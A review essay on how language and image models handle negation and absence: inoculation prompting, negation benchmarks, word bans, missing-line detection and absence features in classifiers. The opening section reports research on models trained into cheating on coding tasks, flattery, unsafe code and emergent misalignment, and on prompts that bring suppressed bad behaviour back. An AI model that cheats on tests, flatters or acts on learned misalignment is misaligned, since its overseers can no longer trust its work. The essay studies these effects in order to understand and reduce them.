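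Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works because it makes the bad behaviour less surprising. In the two-number model above, suppose $m$ now marks a request for unsafe code, and the model already follows such requests, so that $b$ starts at 5 instead of 0. The model writes unsafe code 97% of the time when asked, so the gradient from a training example with the request is small and raises $a$ and $b$ by only 0.03 each. The rate of unsafe code without the request stays at about 17%, whereas the same step with an unfamiliar warning raised it to 32%.

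Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by first teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best elicited a behaviour before training tended to be the best inoculations against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases.

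But one of their results doesn't fit. The inoculation prompts reduced the cheating their main coding model learned, even though none of them had made it cheat before training. Small changes in wording also mattered. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Inoculation differs from Enkhbayar's warnings in two ways. The instruction is in the user's prompt, so the model doesn't learn to produce it in its answers. The instruction also makes bad text likely in advance by requesting it, which a warning may not do. A warning in the right place might therefore work as an inoculation. Earlier research had found that models trained on insecure code were less prone to emergent misalignment when users had requested the code for educational purposes. Tan and colleagues found that these models behaved much like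 inoculated ones. This counts against Enkhbayar's general conclusion that models learn what follows a context but not why it appeared there, since the reason for the request changed what models learned from the same kind of code.

Inoculated models can still produce the behaviour they have learned to hold back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts most likely to bring it back are those that produce an internal state similar to the one the training prompts produced. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one model family.

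*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the marker. On test questions like those in training, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.38 with a prompt about a sandbox, 0.43 with one about a simulation and 0.51 with one about a quarantine. Prompts that negated the training instruction also often brought back the bad behaviour, although the effect varied widely in strength between training runs. The behaviour depended more on the invented word than on the meaning of the sentence around it.

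One possible remedy is to add the missing contrast to the training set. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) trains on clean examples alongside the bad ones and puts negations of the inoculation prompt before some of the clean ones. For example, if the bad examples follow "You write every response in ALL CAPS", some of the clean examples follow a negation of that sentence. The model then has to use the negation to predict which kind of response comes next.

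### What ordinary text teaches about "not"

Documents written by people rarely come in such matched pairs. In *Probing Negation in Language Models*, Singh, Goel and colleagues argue that this could make it hard for a model to learn what "not" does. "The boy was born in America" and "The boy was not born in America" can both be true if they are about different boys. If the two sentences appear in separate documents, the model is trained to predict the same last word with and without "not".

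They illustrate the problem with made-up probabilities for what two boys like and don't like to eat:

| Sentence | Fruit | Vegetables | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boy likes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| First boy doesn't like | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second boy likes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second boy doesn't like | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "The boy" likes, either boy equally likely | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
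| "The boy" doesn't like, either boy equally likely | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For each boy, the most likely food changes when "not" appears. If the text doesn't show which boy it is about, "fruit" is the best prediction for both sentences, with the same probability, and cross-entropy rewards the model for learning this. If the sentence is 90% likely to be about the first boy, the best prediction changes from meat to fruit when "not" appears. A model therefore needs to learn when a word or phrase refers to one particular person or thing, as "Einstein" usually does. Singh and colleagues suspect that text alone gives too little evidence of this.

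A simple classifier could tell from the final layer of two older language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, whether a sentence contained "not", with about 98% accuracy. This gave Singh and colleagues reason to look for an explanation other than the models failing to notice the word. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, because they tested only factual statements, whose subjects are mostly unambiguous, and didn't compare them with sentences like the one about the boy.

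Rezaei and Blanco (2025) test a remedy for language models' trouble with negation in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*. They suspect that models lack examples in which adding or removing a negation decides whether a text makes sense. Rarity alone is a weak explanation, because about a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, according to an estimate they cite.

They made such examples from Wikipedia. For instance, "The computer screen stayed blank" fits with "It didn't display any images" but not with "It displayed some images". They used grammar rules to add a negation to affirmative sentences and remove it from negative ones, and the rules were correct in 96 of the 100 cases they checked. In one task, the model had to predict whether the second sentence actually came after the first. In a harder task, it was given only the first sentence and had to predict whether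 the next one would contain a negation. Both tasks used ordinary cross-entropy, without the unlikelihood loss that Hosseini and colleagues had used for the same purpose.

Rezaei and Blanco gave the models this extra training on up to a million sentence pairs, then fine-tuned them on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations. Each passage also has three edited versions: a paraphrase, one that changes what the negation applies to, and one that removes the negation. The table gives results for the first task. "Consistent" is the share of questions that a model answered correctly for the original passage and all three edits.

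| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistent before | Consistent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4% | 47.8% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| BERT-large | 48.5% | 51.9% | 3.6% | 11.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2% | 57.3% | 2.4% | 17.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9% | 68.0% | 29.6% | 34.0% |

All the gains in accuracy were statistically significant, but the best of these models was consistent on only about a third of the questions. Most of the models also improved on passages whose negation the editors had removed, so the extra training may have taught something broader than the meaning of "not". BERT and RoBERTa are small and old by current standards, and larger models may already have learned from ordinary text what these models learned from extra training.

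Rezaei and Blanco also tried only adding negations and only removing them. Either version helped most of the models, but doing both consistently worked better, as we would expect if the contrast matters. When every false continuation comes from adding a "not", a model can do well by treating the word as a sign that the continuation is false. That shortcut fails when half of the false continuations come from removing a "not", so the model has to compare the two sentences.

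## Tests of how models answer when a prompt says "not"

Researchers usually test the prompt claim with pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation. If a model gives the same answers with and without "not", it isn't acting on the word. The strong form of the claim predicts identical answers for every pair, so it fails if "not" shifts a model's answers even partly in the right direction. A weaker form predicts only that models often get negated prompts wrong.

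### Early language models

In *What BERT is not* (2019), Allyson Ettinger compared the probabilities that BERT gave to a true and a false ending of the same sentence. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every simple affirmative sentence, such as "A robin is a bird", but in none of the simple negated ones. After "A robin is not a", for example, it still gave "bird" a higher probability than the true ending.

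BERT did much better on negated sentences that people might plausibly say. On a very small set of these, the larger of two versions rated the true ending more likely every time, and the smaller one did so 87.5% of the time. BERT may have succeeded without using the "not", because the true ending of a natural sentence may also be the one that best fits the other words. Its top predictions for a single blank could include both "difficult" and "easy", and in one pair of sentences its completions described a fast-food dinner as a romantic first date in one and as not one in the other.

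*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) introduced the set of negated facts that Hosseini and colleagues later used. BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". For all but one type of fact, adding the negation left the larger BERT's first choice unchanged in 13% to 54% of pairs. The negation therefore often did change the answer, occasionally in a sensible way, as when BERT completed "The capital of X is not" with words such as "known" and "listed" instead of cities.

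They also trained a BERT from scratch on invented facts, with as many negated sentences as affirmative ones. It learned about 90% of the training sentences but completed only about 20% of new ones correctly, whether or not they contained "not". When they fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right, although the false ones differed from true ones only by an added or missing "not". So failing to fill in the blanks didn't mean that this kind of network couldn't represent negation.

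*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) repeated such tests on larger models. The table compares three of them. The error score measures how much of the model's confidence goes to words that the negation rules out, such as "painkiller" after "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". The other rows give the models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

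| | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score on negated facts | 0.083 | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Inference, two choices (RTE) | 21.1% | 52.5% | 76.7% |
| Inference, three choices (SNLI) | 31.6% | 26.7% | 64.0% |
| Inference about categories, two choices (MoNLI) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% |

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, was the worst at avoiding ruled-out words but the best at two of the three inference tasks. Sentence completion and inference tasks evidently measure different abilities. A larger model has memorised more facts, which makes the ruled-out word a stronger candidate when it completes a sentence. The exception among the inference tasks was the category task, which requires recognising that a man who doesn't own a dog may still own another animal. Truong and colleagues suspect that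 InstructGPT knew that a dog is an animal and wrongly applied this to the negated sentence.

In a small trial, ChatGPT did well on difficult examples from the same tests, and Truong and colleagues warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

### What later tests ask

Recent tests often go beyond simple questions such as "is a robin a bird?". *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can apply a specified meaning of "not". One such meaning is default negation, a convention from logic programming in which "not X" holds whenever the given rules can't establish X. The paper reports that following the requested meaning "remains unsolved below the frontier", and that the difficulty lies in applying the rules. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) adds negations to questions from existing benchmarks.

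The form of the negation still matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not". A model that had learned negation as one general operation should handle both equally well. The same paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% under a compound one. Measuring the effect of the prohibition would require comparing these figures with how often the models endorsed the same actions when nothing prohibited them.

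### Forbidding a word

Rana (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Semantic Gravity Wells* for instructions of the form "do not use the word X". This preprint by an independent researcher covers one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Rana collected 2,500 prompts that call for a particular word, such as "You use scissors to ___ paper", and measured the probability of that word. Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

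| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or higher | 903 | 43.9% |

The ban failed more often when the word had been more likely, but it clearly had an effect. Without it, at least 80% of the answers in the last row would have contained the word.

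The average of 43.9% combines prompts on which the ban had very different effects. Rana sorted the prompts into successes and failures by the model's answer. In the last row, 465 were successes and 438 were failures. The ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes and 0.19 in the failures. Part of this gap follows from the sorting, as Rana acknowledges, because a prompt can only fail if the word is still likely. But sorting could not produce an average drop of 0.90 in about half of the prompts if the ban had no effect. The strong form of the prompt claim is therefore false for this model. The smaller drop in the failures shows that the ban can have some effect even when the model answers wrongly.

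A model may understand a ban and still break it because it gives more weight to being right. If a model is told not to say "Jupiter" and must complete "The largest planet in our solar system is" with one word, it has to either break the ban or say something false, because no other answer is correct.

Naming a word to forbid it could also make the word more likely, an effect known as priming. Kassner and Schütze had shown that mentioning a word can have this effect on BERT, which completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the word's probability in 27.2% of the failures and 12.8% of the successes, or about 16% of all prompts. The difference between the two groups is hard to interpret, because in a failure the model answers with the forbidden word, and if that word was unlikely before the ban, its probability has almost certainly risen. Rana also didn't include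 prompts that mention the word without forbidding it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the mention from that of "do not". Rana recommends bans that avoid the word, such as "Do not mention any cities", but hasn't tested them.

The first version of the preprint, from January 2026, made a much stronger claim about priming, attributing 87.5% of failures to it. The evidence came from attention, the mechanism that a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) uses to bring information from other tokens to the one it is processing. In most failures, the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "do not". Rana later found errors in the code, reran all the experiments and checked the successes as well. The same pattern appeared in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so it can't explain why a ban fails. The new results also replace the first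 version's average drops in probability, which were 22.8 percentage points for successes and 5.2 for failures.

Rana looked inside the model for the place where successes and failures diverge. The logit lens, which reads the internal state after each layer as if it were the last, showed the forbidden word becoming likely only in the late layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. For words with an initial probability of at least 0.8, these parts of the last layer changed the word's logit as follows:

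| | Feed-forward part | Attention part |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failures | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Without the ban, the contributions were nearly the same for both groups of prompts. So when the ban succeeded, it worked mostly by weakening the feed-forward part's push toward the word, and to a lesser extent by strengthening attention's push against it.

To test what the late layers cause, Rana used activation patching on 250 prompts, copying the internal state at the answer position from a run without the ban into a run with it, one layer at a time. In the successes, copying raised the word's probability by no more than 0.07 at any layer up to the third-last, and by 0.38 at the last. The last-layer figure adds little, because the state there determines the output, so copying it restores the prediction from the run without the ban. The small effects at earlier layers are more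 informative, because they suggest that the remaining layers could still use information about the ban from other positions to suppress the word again.

### Captions about what a picture lacks

Image-caption models come much closer to ignoring "not". Alhamoud and colleagues gave CLIP and similar models a picture and four captions that affirmed or denied the presence of various objects, and took the caption whose vector best matched the picture's as the model's choice. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negated.

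Guessing would have scored 25%, so a score of 3% points to a systematic error. We would expect this error from a model that ignores the "not". For a photograph of a dog, the right caption might be "This image does not include a cat" and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores the "not" would choose the wrong caption because it mentions the dog.

The problem looked smaller in a search test by Alhamoud and colleagues, who added statements such as "There is no cat in the image" to ordinary captions. CLIP and two versions trained on other data found the right picture among their first five results about 7 percentage points less often than with the original captions. This is a weak test of negation, because a model can ignore the added statement and find the picture from the rest of the caption. When the researchers used pairs of generated pictures that differed in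 the presence of one object, the drop was larger, up to 23 points for one model.

The vectors for the captions help explain the errors. CLIP gave overlapping vectors to captions that affirmed an object and captions that negated it. ConCLIP, a version that other researchers had trained to handle negation, separated the two kinds but gave almost the same vector to every negated caption, whichever object it mentioned. A text-only model's vectors distinguished both the negation and the object, so the difficulty isn't common to all networks that turn sentences into vectors.

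Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did SigLIP, but different training helped. The next table shows how often CLIP and NegCLIP, a version trained to be more sensitive to sentence structure, chose the right caption for photographs from the COCO dataset.

| Fine-tuning | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary captions | 34.7% | 28.9% |
| Captions with negations | 47.3% | 40.4% |
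| The same, plus multiple-choice training | 54.4% | 56.2% |

More training on ordinary captions didn't help, so the gain in the third row came from the negations. The multiple-choice training added a cross-entropy loss over four captions for each picture, three of which affirmed or denied something incorrectly. CLIP's usual loss relies on the captions of other pictures, which a model can usually reject without using the "no". *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the trouble with negation depends on how models compare pictures with text, as well as on a shortage of data. The results in the table suggest that both matter, and even the best-scoring model gets more than four in ten questions wrong.

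Models that answer questions about pictures have similar trouble. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions containing negations, and they did substantially worse than on the original questions. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose. A trend among small models can therefore reverse among larger ones, which is also a reason not to assume that the findings of Truong and colleagues apply to current systems.

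### Noticing what is missing

A prompt can also require a model to respond to an absence that no word marks. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code. The score, called F1, reaches 100% only if a model names every missing line and no others. These are some of the results, where "thinking" means that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering:

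| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% | 40.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

A simple program could solve all these tasks by comparing the two texts line by line. The leaderboard on the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had the same top scores in June 2026, so it doesn't show how later models perform.

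Fu and colleagues think attention is the cause. Each token has a list of numbers called a key, and attention retrieves information from the tokens whose keys best match a query the model computes. A deleted line has no tokens and therefore no key. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" in every gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without thinking rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits the explanation, but the marker also shows where each gap is, which makes the task easier for any reader.

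They also compared removals with insertions. Three models scored about 99.5% at finding lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into poems. But such lines stand out even to someone who has never seen the original poem, whereas finding a missing line requires comparing two texts. The comparison with insertions therefore exaggerates how much of the difficulty comes from absence itself.

Finding a missing line is an instance of "c and not x", where $c$ means that the line is in the original and $x$ that it is in the copy. The high scores on numbers don't establish that models can compute this reliably, because many of the sequences run in regular steps. A missing number in such a sequence leaves a jump between its neighbours, which a model could detect without representing the absence of anything.

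A model that notices a gap may still not know what it means. A name missing from a guest list shows that the person wasn't invited only if the list is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether models can make this kind of distinction by asking them to choose between a certified "no" and "unknown".

Omissions matter in practice when one language model checks another's work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models reviewing AI-written clinical notes tend to miss information that the notes leave out. Markers can't help here, because whoever inserted them would already have to know what was missing. In an automatic search for better instructions, the best prompt made the reviewer check whether each item on a list of expected items was present. A model can use this method even if it can't detect omissions directly.

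## Evidence from inside image classifiers

A model that fails a test with "not" may still have features that respond to absence, so testing the representation claim requires looking inside trained networks. Image classifiers are a convenient place to start because researchers can add something to a picture and measure how each unit reacts.

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture. The units that share a set of weights form a channel, and the channel's activations show where the pattern it detects occurs. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined the weights between channels in InceptionV1. This network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

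"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports that curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 have positive weights from simpler detectors of similarly oriented curves and negative weights from detectors of curves with the opposite orientation. The network also has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over three layers before later units combine them. Another unit responds to black-and-white pictures. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it is active when they are inactive.

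ImageNet's labels name objects, not the direction a dog faces or a lack of colour, so gradient descent found these arrangements without labels for them. But they are a few examples from one network, and Olah and colleagues offered what they called anecdotal evidence that similar circuits form in other networks. *What is Missing?*, by Robin Hesse and colleagues, has since tested every channel of a layer in several networks for encoded absences.

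### How a small network learned "no green pixel"

The first experiment used a network small enough to inspect completely. The 20,000 generated pictures each had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels, and half also had one green pixel. The network had two hidden channels, two outputs ("green" and "no green") and no biases.

After training, one hidden channel responded to green and the other to red and blue. The "no green" output had a negative weight from the green channel and a positive weight from the red-and-blue channel. Its average value was 0.22 for pictures without a green pixel, and adding one lowered the average to −0.11.

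The derivative of the loss explains the negative weight. Let $g$ be the activation of the green channel, $w$ its weight to the "no green" output, $p$ the probability that the network gives to "no green", and $y$ the target. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,g$$

If the picture has no green pixel, $g$ is 0 and the example doesn't change $w$. If it has one, $y$ is 0, so the derivative is positive and the gradient step lowers $w$. Once the hidden channel responds only to green, every example that changes this weight lowers it. Contrary to the loss claim, training therefore builds the absence detector by pushing against a wrong answer.

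Without a bias, only the positive weight on red and blue pixels can make the "no green" output positive, and one green pixel has to outweigh all of them. If each red or blue pixel added 1 to the total and a green pixel subtracted 20, an image with 8 to 12 red and blue pixels would total 8 to 12 without green and −12 to −8 with one green pixel.

The "green" output had the opposite signs, with a negative weight from the red-and-blue channel. It therefore meets the definition of encoding the absence of red pixels, although these don't help distinguish the two classes. The lack of biases probably explains this too, since the output could only fall below zero through a negative weight from pixels that are always present.

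Training didn't always succeed, so the researchers ran it five times and reported the best network. The experiment is also a limited test of the representation claim, because "no green" was one of the labels, and a defender of the claim could reply that the network only learned its target. Networks trained on ImageNet are a better test, because ImageNet's labels name only things that are in the picture.

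### Why common explanations miss absences

Absence features may be common, but researchers rarely report them, partly because the usual tools are designed to find what is present. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to an output and show the result as a heatmap. Feature visualisation searches for the pictures or patterns that most activate a unit.

Hesse and colleagues applied heatmaps and a search for the most activating patches to the "no green" output. In a picture without green, the heatmap highlighted the red and blue pixels, and the most activating patches also showed red and blue. Both results are correct, since those pixels activate the output, but neither shows that green matters. A heatmap can't highlight green pixels that are absent from the picture, and a search for the highest activation excludes anything that lowers it.

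Counterfactual explanations, which look for a change to the picture that would change the network's answer, did find the green pixel. But changing a green pixel to another colour both removes green and adds the other colour, so the method couldn't show whether the network relied on the presence of green, its absence, or both.

To address this, the researchers use the same tools to look for evidence against an answer. For example, they compute the heatmap for the "Irish setter" output on photographs of other things, where a spaniel's snout may appear with a negative contribution. They also search for the patterns that activate a unit least. Both methods revealed the green pixel. However, negative contributions are noisy and don't prove on their own that the network encodes an absence. Many attribution methods also discard the sign, which makes evidence against an answer look like evidence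 for it.

Activations alone can also mislead because a highly active channel may be lowering the score of an answer. After a ReLU, a channel's activation can't be negative, but its contribution to the score can. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each channel of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, contributed to the score of the network's top answer on 50,000 photographs. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones as well. In later layers this link weakened, and each channel more consistently either raised or lowered the score. We would expect this if large networks often put the minus sign in the readout of a feature for X instead of building a separate feature for "not X".

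### Patches that suppress a channel

For the ImageNet test, Hesse and co-authors took each channel in the last layer before the classifier and found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then searched other photographs for the 48-by-48-pixel patches that activated the channel least, pasted one into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs, and measured the average activation again. They also tested random patches to control for the effect of pasting in any square.

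| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches reduced activation by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, both convolutional networks. Random patches reduced it by about 10%. Larger patches had a greater effect. In VGG19, average activation fell to 2.14 with 32-pixel patches and to −0.38 with 64-pixel patches.

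The result is weaker for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and processes them as tokens. The token used for its final answer hardly reacted to pasted patches, so the researchers recorded the lowest activation among all the tokens. This minimum captures the strongest local suppression, but any patch tends to lower it, including the most activating ones. The least activating patches lowered it by 0.10 and random patches by 0.04.

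The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These counts are limited evidence because the researchers had chosen each channel's patches for producing low activations, and a significant difference can be tiny. The average size of the drop in the two convolutional networks is better evidence, and so is the finding that the patches still suppressed the channel when pasted into photographs that strongly activated it.

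That second point partly answers an objection from Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. They argue that the images that activate a unit least may have little effect on a network's computation, because a ReLU turns every negative total into 0. A negative weight matters when something else in the same image excites the unit, for example when a duck's bill looks like a banana but the "banana" unit must stay off. They therefore recommend studying images that excite and inhibit a unit at once. Pasting a suppressing patch into a highly activating photograph creates such an image.

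But the objection also applies to the measurements. Some of the averages are negative, so they must include values that a ReLU would set to zero. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 at each of 100 positions, and a patch lowers ten of them to −17. The average drops from 3 to 1. After a ReLU sets those ten values to zero, the average is 2.7. A large fall in the average before the ReLU can therefore make little difference to the layers that follow.

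A further experiment on ResNet-50 measured predictions instead. For each photograph that the network had classified correctly, the researchers identified the most important channel in the second-last layer and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the photograph's border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. A patch that shows another animal is also evidence for that animal, which probably explains much of the difference without any role for absence. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, predictions changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression therefore affects the network's predictions, but the effect is modest on this measure. The experiment may underestimate the effect, because the patches targeted only one channel per photograph.

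The difference also varied with layer depth. In the first of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers, the average activation was 0.07 with random patches and 0.02 with the least activating ones. The gap was proportionally much smaller in the two middle blocks (0.45 against 0.38, and 0.24 against 0.18) and widened again in the last. The researchers suggest that the middle layers mainly build features from what is present, while the last layers use absences to decide between similar answers, but they didn't test this explanation.

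### Labels that contain "not"

Mu and Andreas had reported neurons with "not" in their descriptions years earlier, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). They studied a scene-recognition network using photographs in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "blue". For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of positions where it was most active, then searched for the combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that best matched those positions. One neuron's description was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

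"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" examined 128 neurons by hand and judged 88 to have a meaningful description. Ten of those descriptions had the form "this AND NOT that". Allowing descriptions of up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average overlap between a description and the image regions where its neuron was active from 0.059 to 0.099, where 1 is a perfect match, so the fit was still loose.

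A NOT in such a description only means that the neuron's strongest activations don't coincide with the negated concept. This is true whether blue inhibits the neuron or the neuron responds to brown and green water and ignores blue. Mu and Andreas also edited a picture of a swimming hole to make the water blue, and several networks changed their answer to "grotto". But the edit removed the original colour as well as adding blue, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Mu and Andreas warned against treating their descriptions as proof of cause.

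Hesse and his co-authors ran this method on VGG19 and ResNet-50 and pasted patches containing the NOT concepts into the photographs. For channels whose labels included a NOT concept, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with NOT patches. In ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both. The labels therefore didn't identify anything that suppressed the channels. The test is slightly biased against the labels, because the descriptions apply to each position in the image separately. A blue patch in the corner doesn't change the brown water in the middle, so it shouldn't make a neuron for "water that is not blue" less active there.

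### Ruling out similar breeds

To see what the suppressing patches had in common, the researchers selected channels in ResNet-50 that accounted for at least 5% of the evidence for some category. For each channel, they compared the patches from that category that activated it most with the patches from any category that activated it least. Channels that responded to features of one category often seemed to be suppressed by features of a similar category. For example, parts of a Leonberger, a large dog breed, suppressed a channel that supports "Border Collie".

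We would expect this pattern if networks learn absence features mainly where X is a serious possibility. If part of a Border Collie's snout is hidden, the lack of Leonberger features is still useful evidence.

The evidence for the pattern is qualitative and rests on three illustrated channels. For each one, the researchers chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand because they looked alike. The full sets were more mixed. As a check, they had ResNet-50 classify the patches on their own, and in each group it assigned at least one to a related category, such as "German shepherd". But about 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so at least one of three random patches would show a dog about 27% of the time. The check is more convincing for the group in which the network recognised an eft, a young newt, because ImageNet has few amphibians.

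Hamblin and colleagues found less order in the later layers of InceptionV1. In the first layer, the least activating images were roughly the most activating ones with their colours reversed, and people could learn to predict one set from the other. In later layers people couldn't, and the pairing looked arbitrary. The two findings are compatible if channels that matter a great deal to one category are more orderly than the rest, but nobody has counted how many channels follow the dog-breed pattern.

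### A bias that moved from presence to absence

The skin-lesion experiment shows a network using an absence that was not labelled. In a real collection of skin photographs, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches, and a network can learn to look for the patches instead of the lesion. Hesse and his co-authors created an extreme version of this problem by adding a coloured patch to every benign lesion in a training set of 1,168 photographs and to none of the malignant ones.

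An existing remedy adds a penalty to the loss. It uses an attribution method to measure how much the patch contributes to the "benign" output, and training then reduces that contribution. The researchers compared it with a penalty that covers both outputs:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{benign}} + a_{\text{malignant}})$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $a$ is the average size of the patch's contribution to each output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The existing remedy replaces the sum with $2a_{\text{benign}}$. The table shows the accuracy of the three networks, averaged over five training runs.

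| Test photographs | No correction | "Benign" output corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on benign lesions, as in training | 99% | 92% | 89% |
| No patches | 51% | 77% | 81% |
| Patches on malignant lesions instead | 2% | 41% | 59% |

When the patches were on the wrong lesions, the uncorrected network was almost always wrong, so it had learned little except the patch. The existing remedy raised accuracy on photographs without patches to 77%, but a coloured patch still counted strongly against "malignant". The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 17% of those with one.

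The classifier's answer depends on which of its two outputs is higher. Suppose the patch originally raised the "benign" output by 2. The penalty discourages this, but lowering the "malignant" output by 2 creates the same gap and isn't penalized. Using the patch still reduces the classification loss, so gradient descent trains the network to lower the "malignant" output when the patch is present. That output then encodes the absence of a patch. Heatmaps for the "malignant" output were consistent with this, showing a negative contribution from the patch.

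Penalising both outputs raised the network's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 17% to 43%, so it still missed more than half of them. On photographs without patches, it and a network trained on unbiased data both scored 81%, although the researchers had chosen $\lambda$ for its performance on unbiased data. The three networks ranked in the same order when only half of the training photographs had the bias, and also when the researchers used a vision transformer. For the transformer, the second penalty raised accuracy with misplaced patches only from 56% to 60%.

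### Artificial patches and mixed neurons

A pasted square looks unnatural in a photograph and covers part of the image. The random patches control for the hard edges and the covered area, but not for everything else about the picture. The researchers also compared pasted patches with changes made by the procedure used to create the original data. In the green-pixel task, both methods lowered the "no green" output to −0.11. In the skin-lesion task, the "malignant" output fell from −0.06 to −0.73 when they added a coloured patch by the original procedure and to −0.98 when they pasted one in. This agreement is reassuring, but a green pixel and a coloured patch are much easier to insert realistically than a Leonberger's snout.

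Interpreting a channel is also harder when it doesn't correspond to one concept. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found a car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over several units that mostly detect dogs. They call this spreading superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, as long as features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together.

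Hamblin and colleagues point out that superposition can produce inhibition unrelated to a unit's meaning. Suppose a car activates a dog channel by 1 as a side effect. A later dog unit can cancel this with a weight of −1 from a second channel that cars also activate. The excitation and inhibition cancel for a photograph of a car, so the dog unit ignores cars. But anything else that activates the second channel will lower the dog unit's activation, and a search for the least activating patches will find it. The dog unit then meets the definition of an encoded absence for a concept that has no bearing on whether the picture shows a dog.

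The definition also covers directions across many neurons, which may match concepts better than single neurons do. Hesse and his co-authors ran their ImageNet tests only on individual channels and neurons, so we don't yet know how often meaningful directions in these networks encode absences.

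## Evidence from inside language models on how "not" is processed

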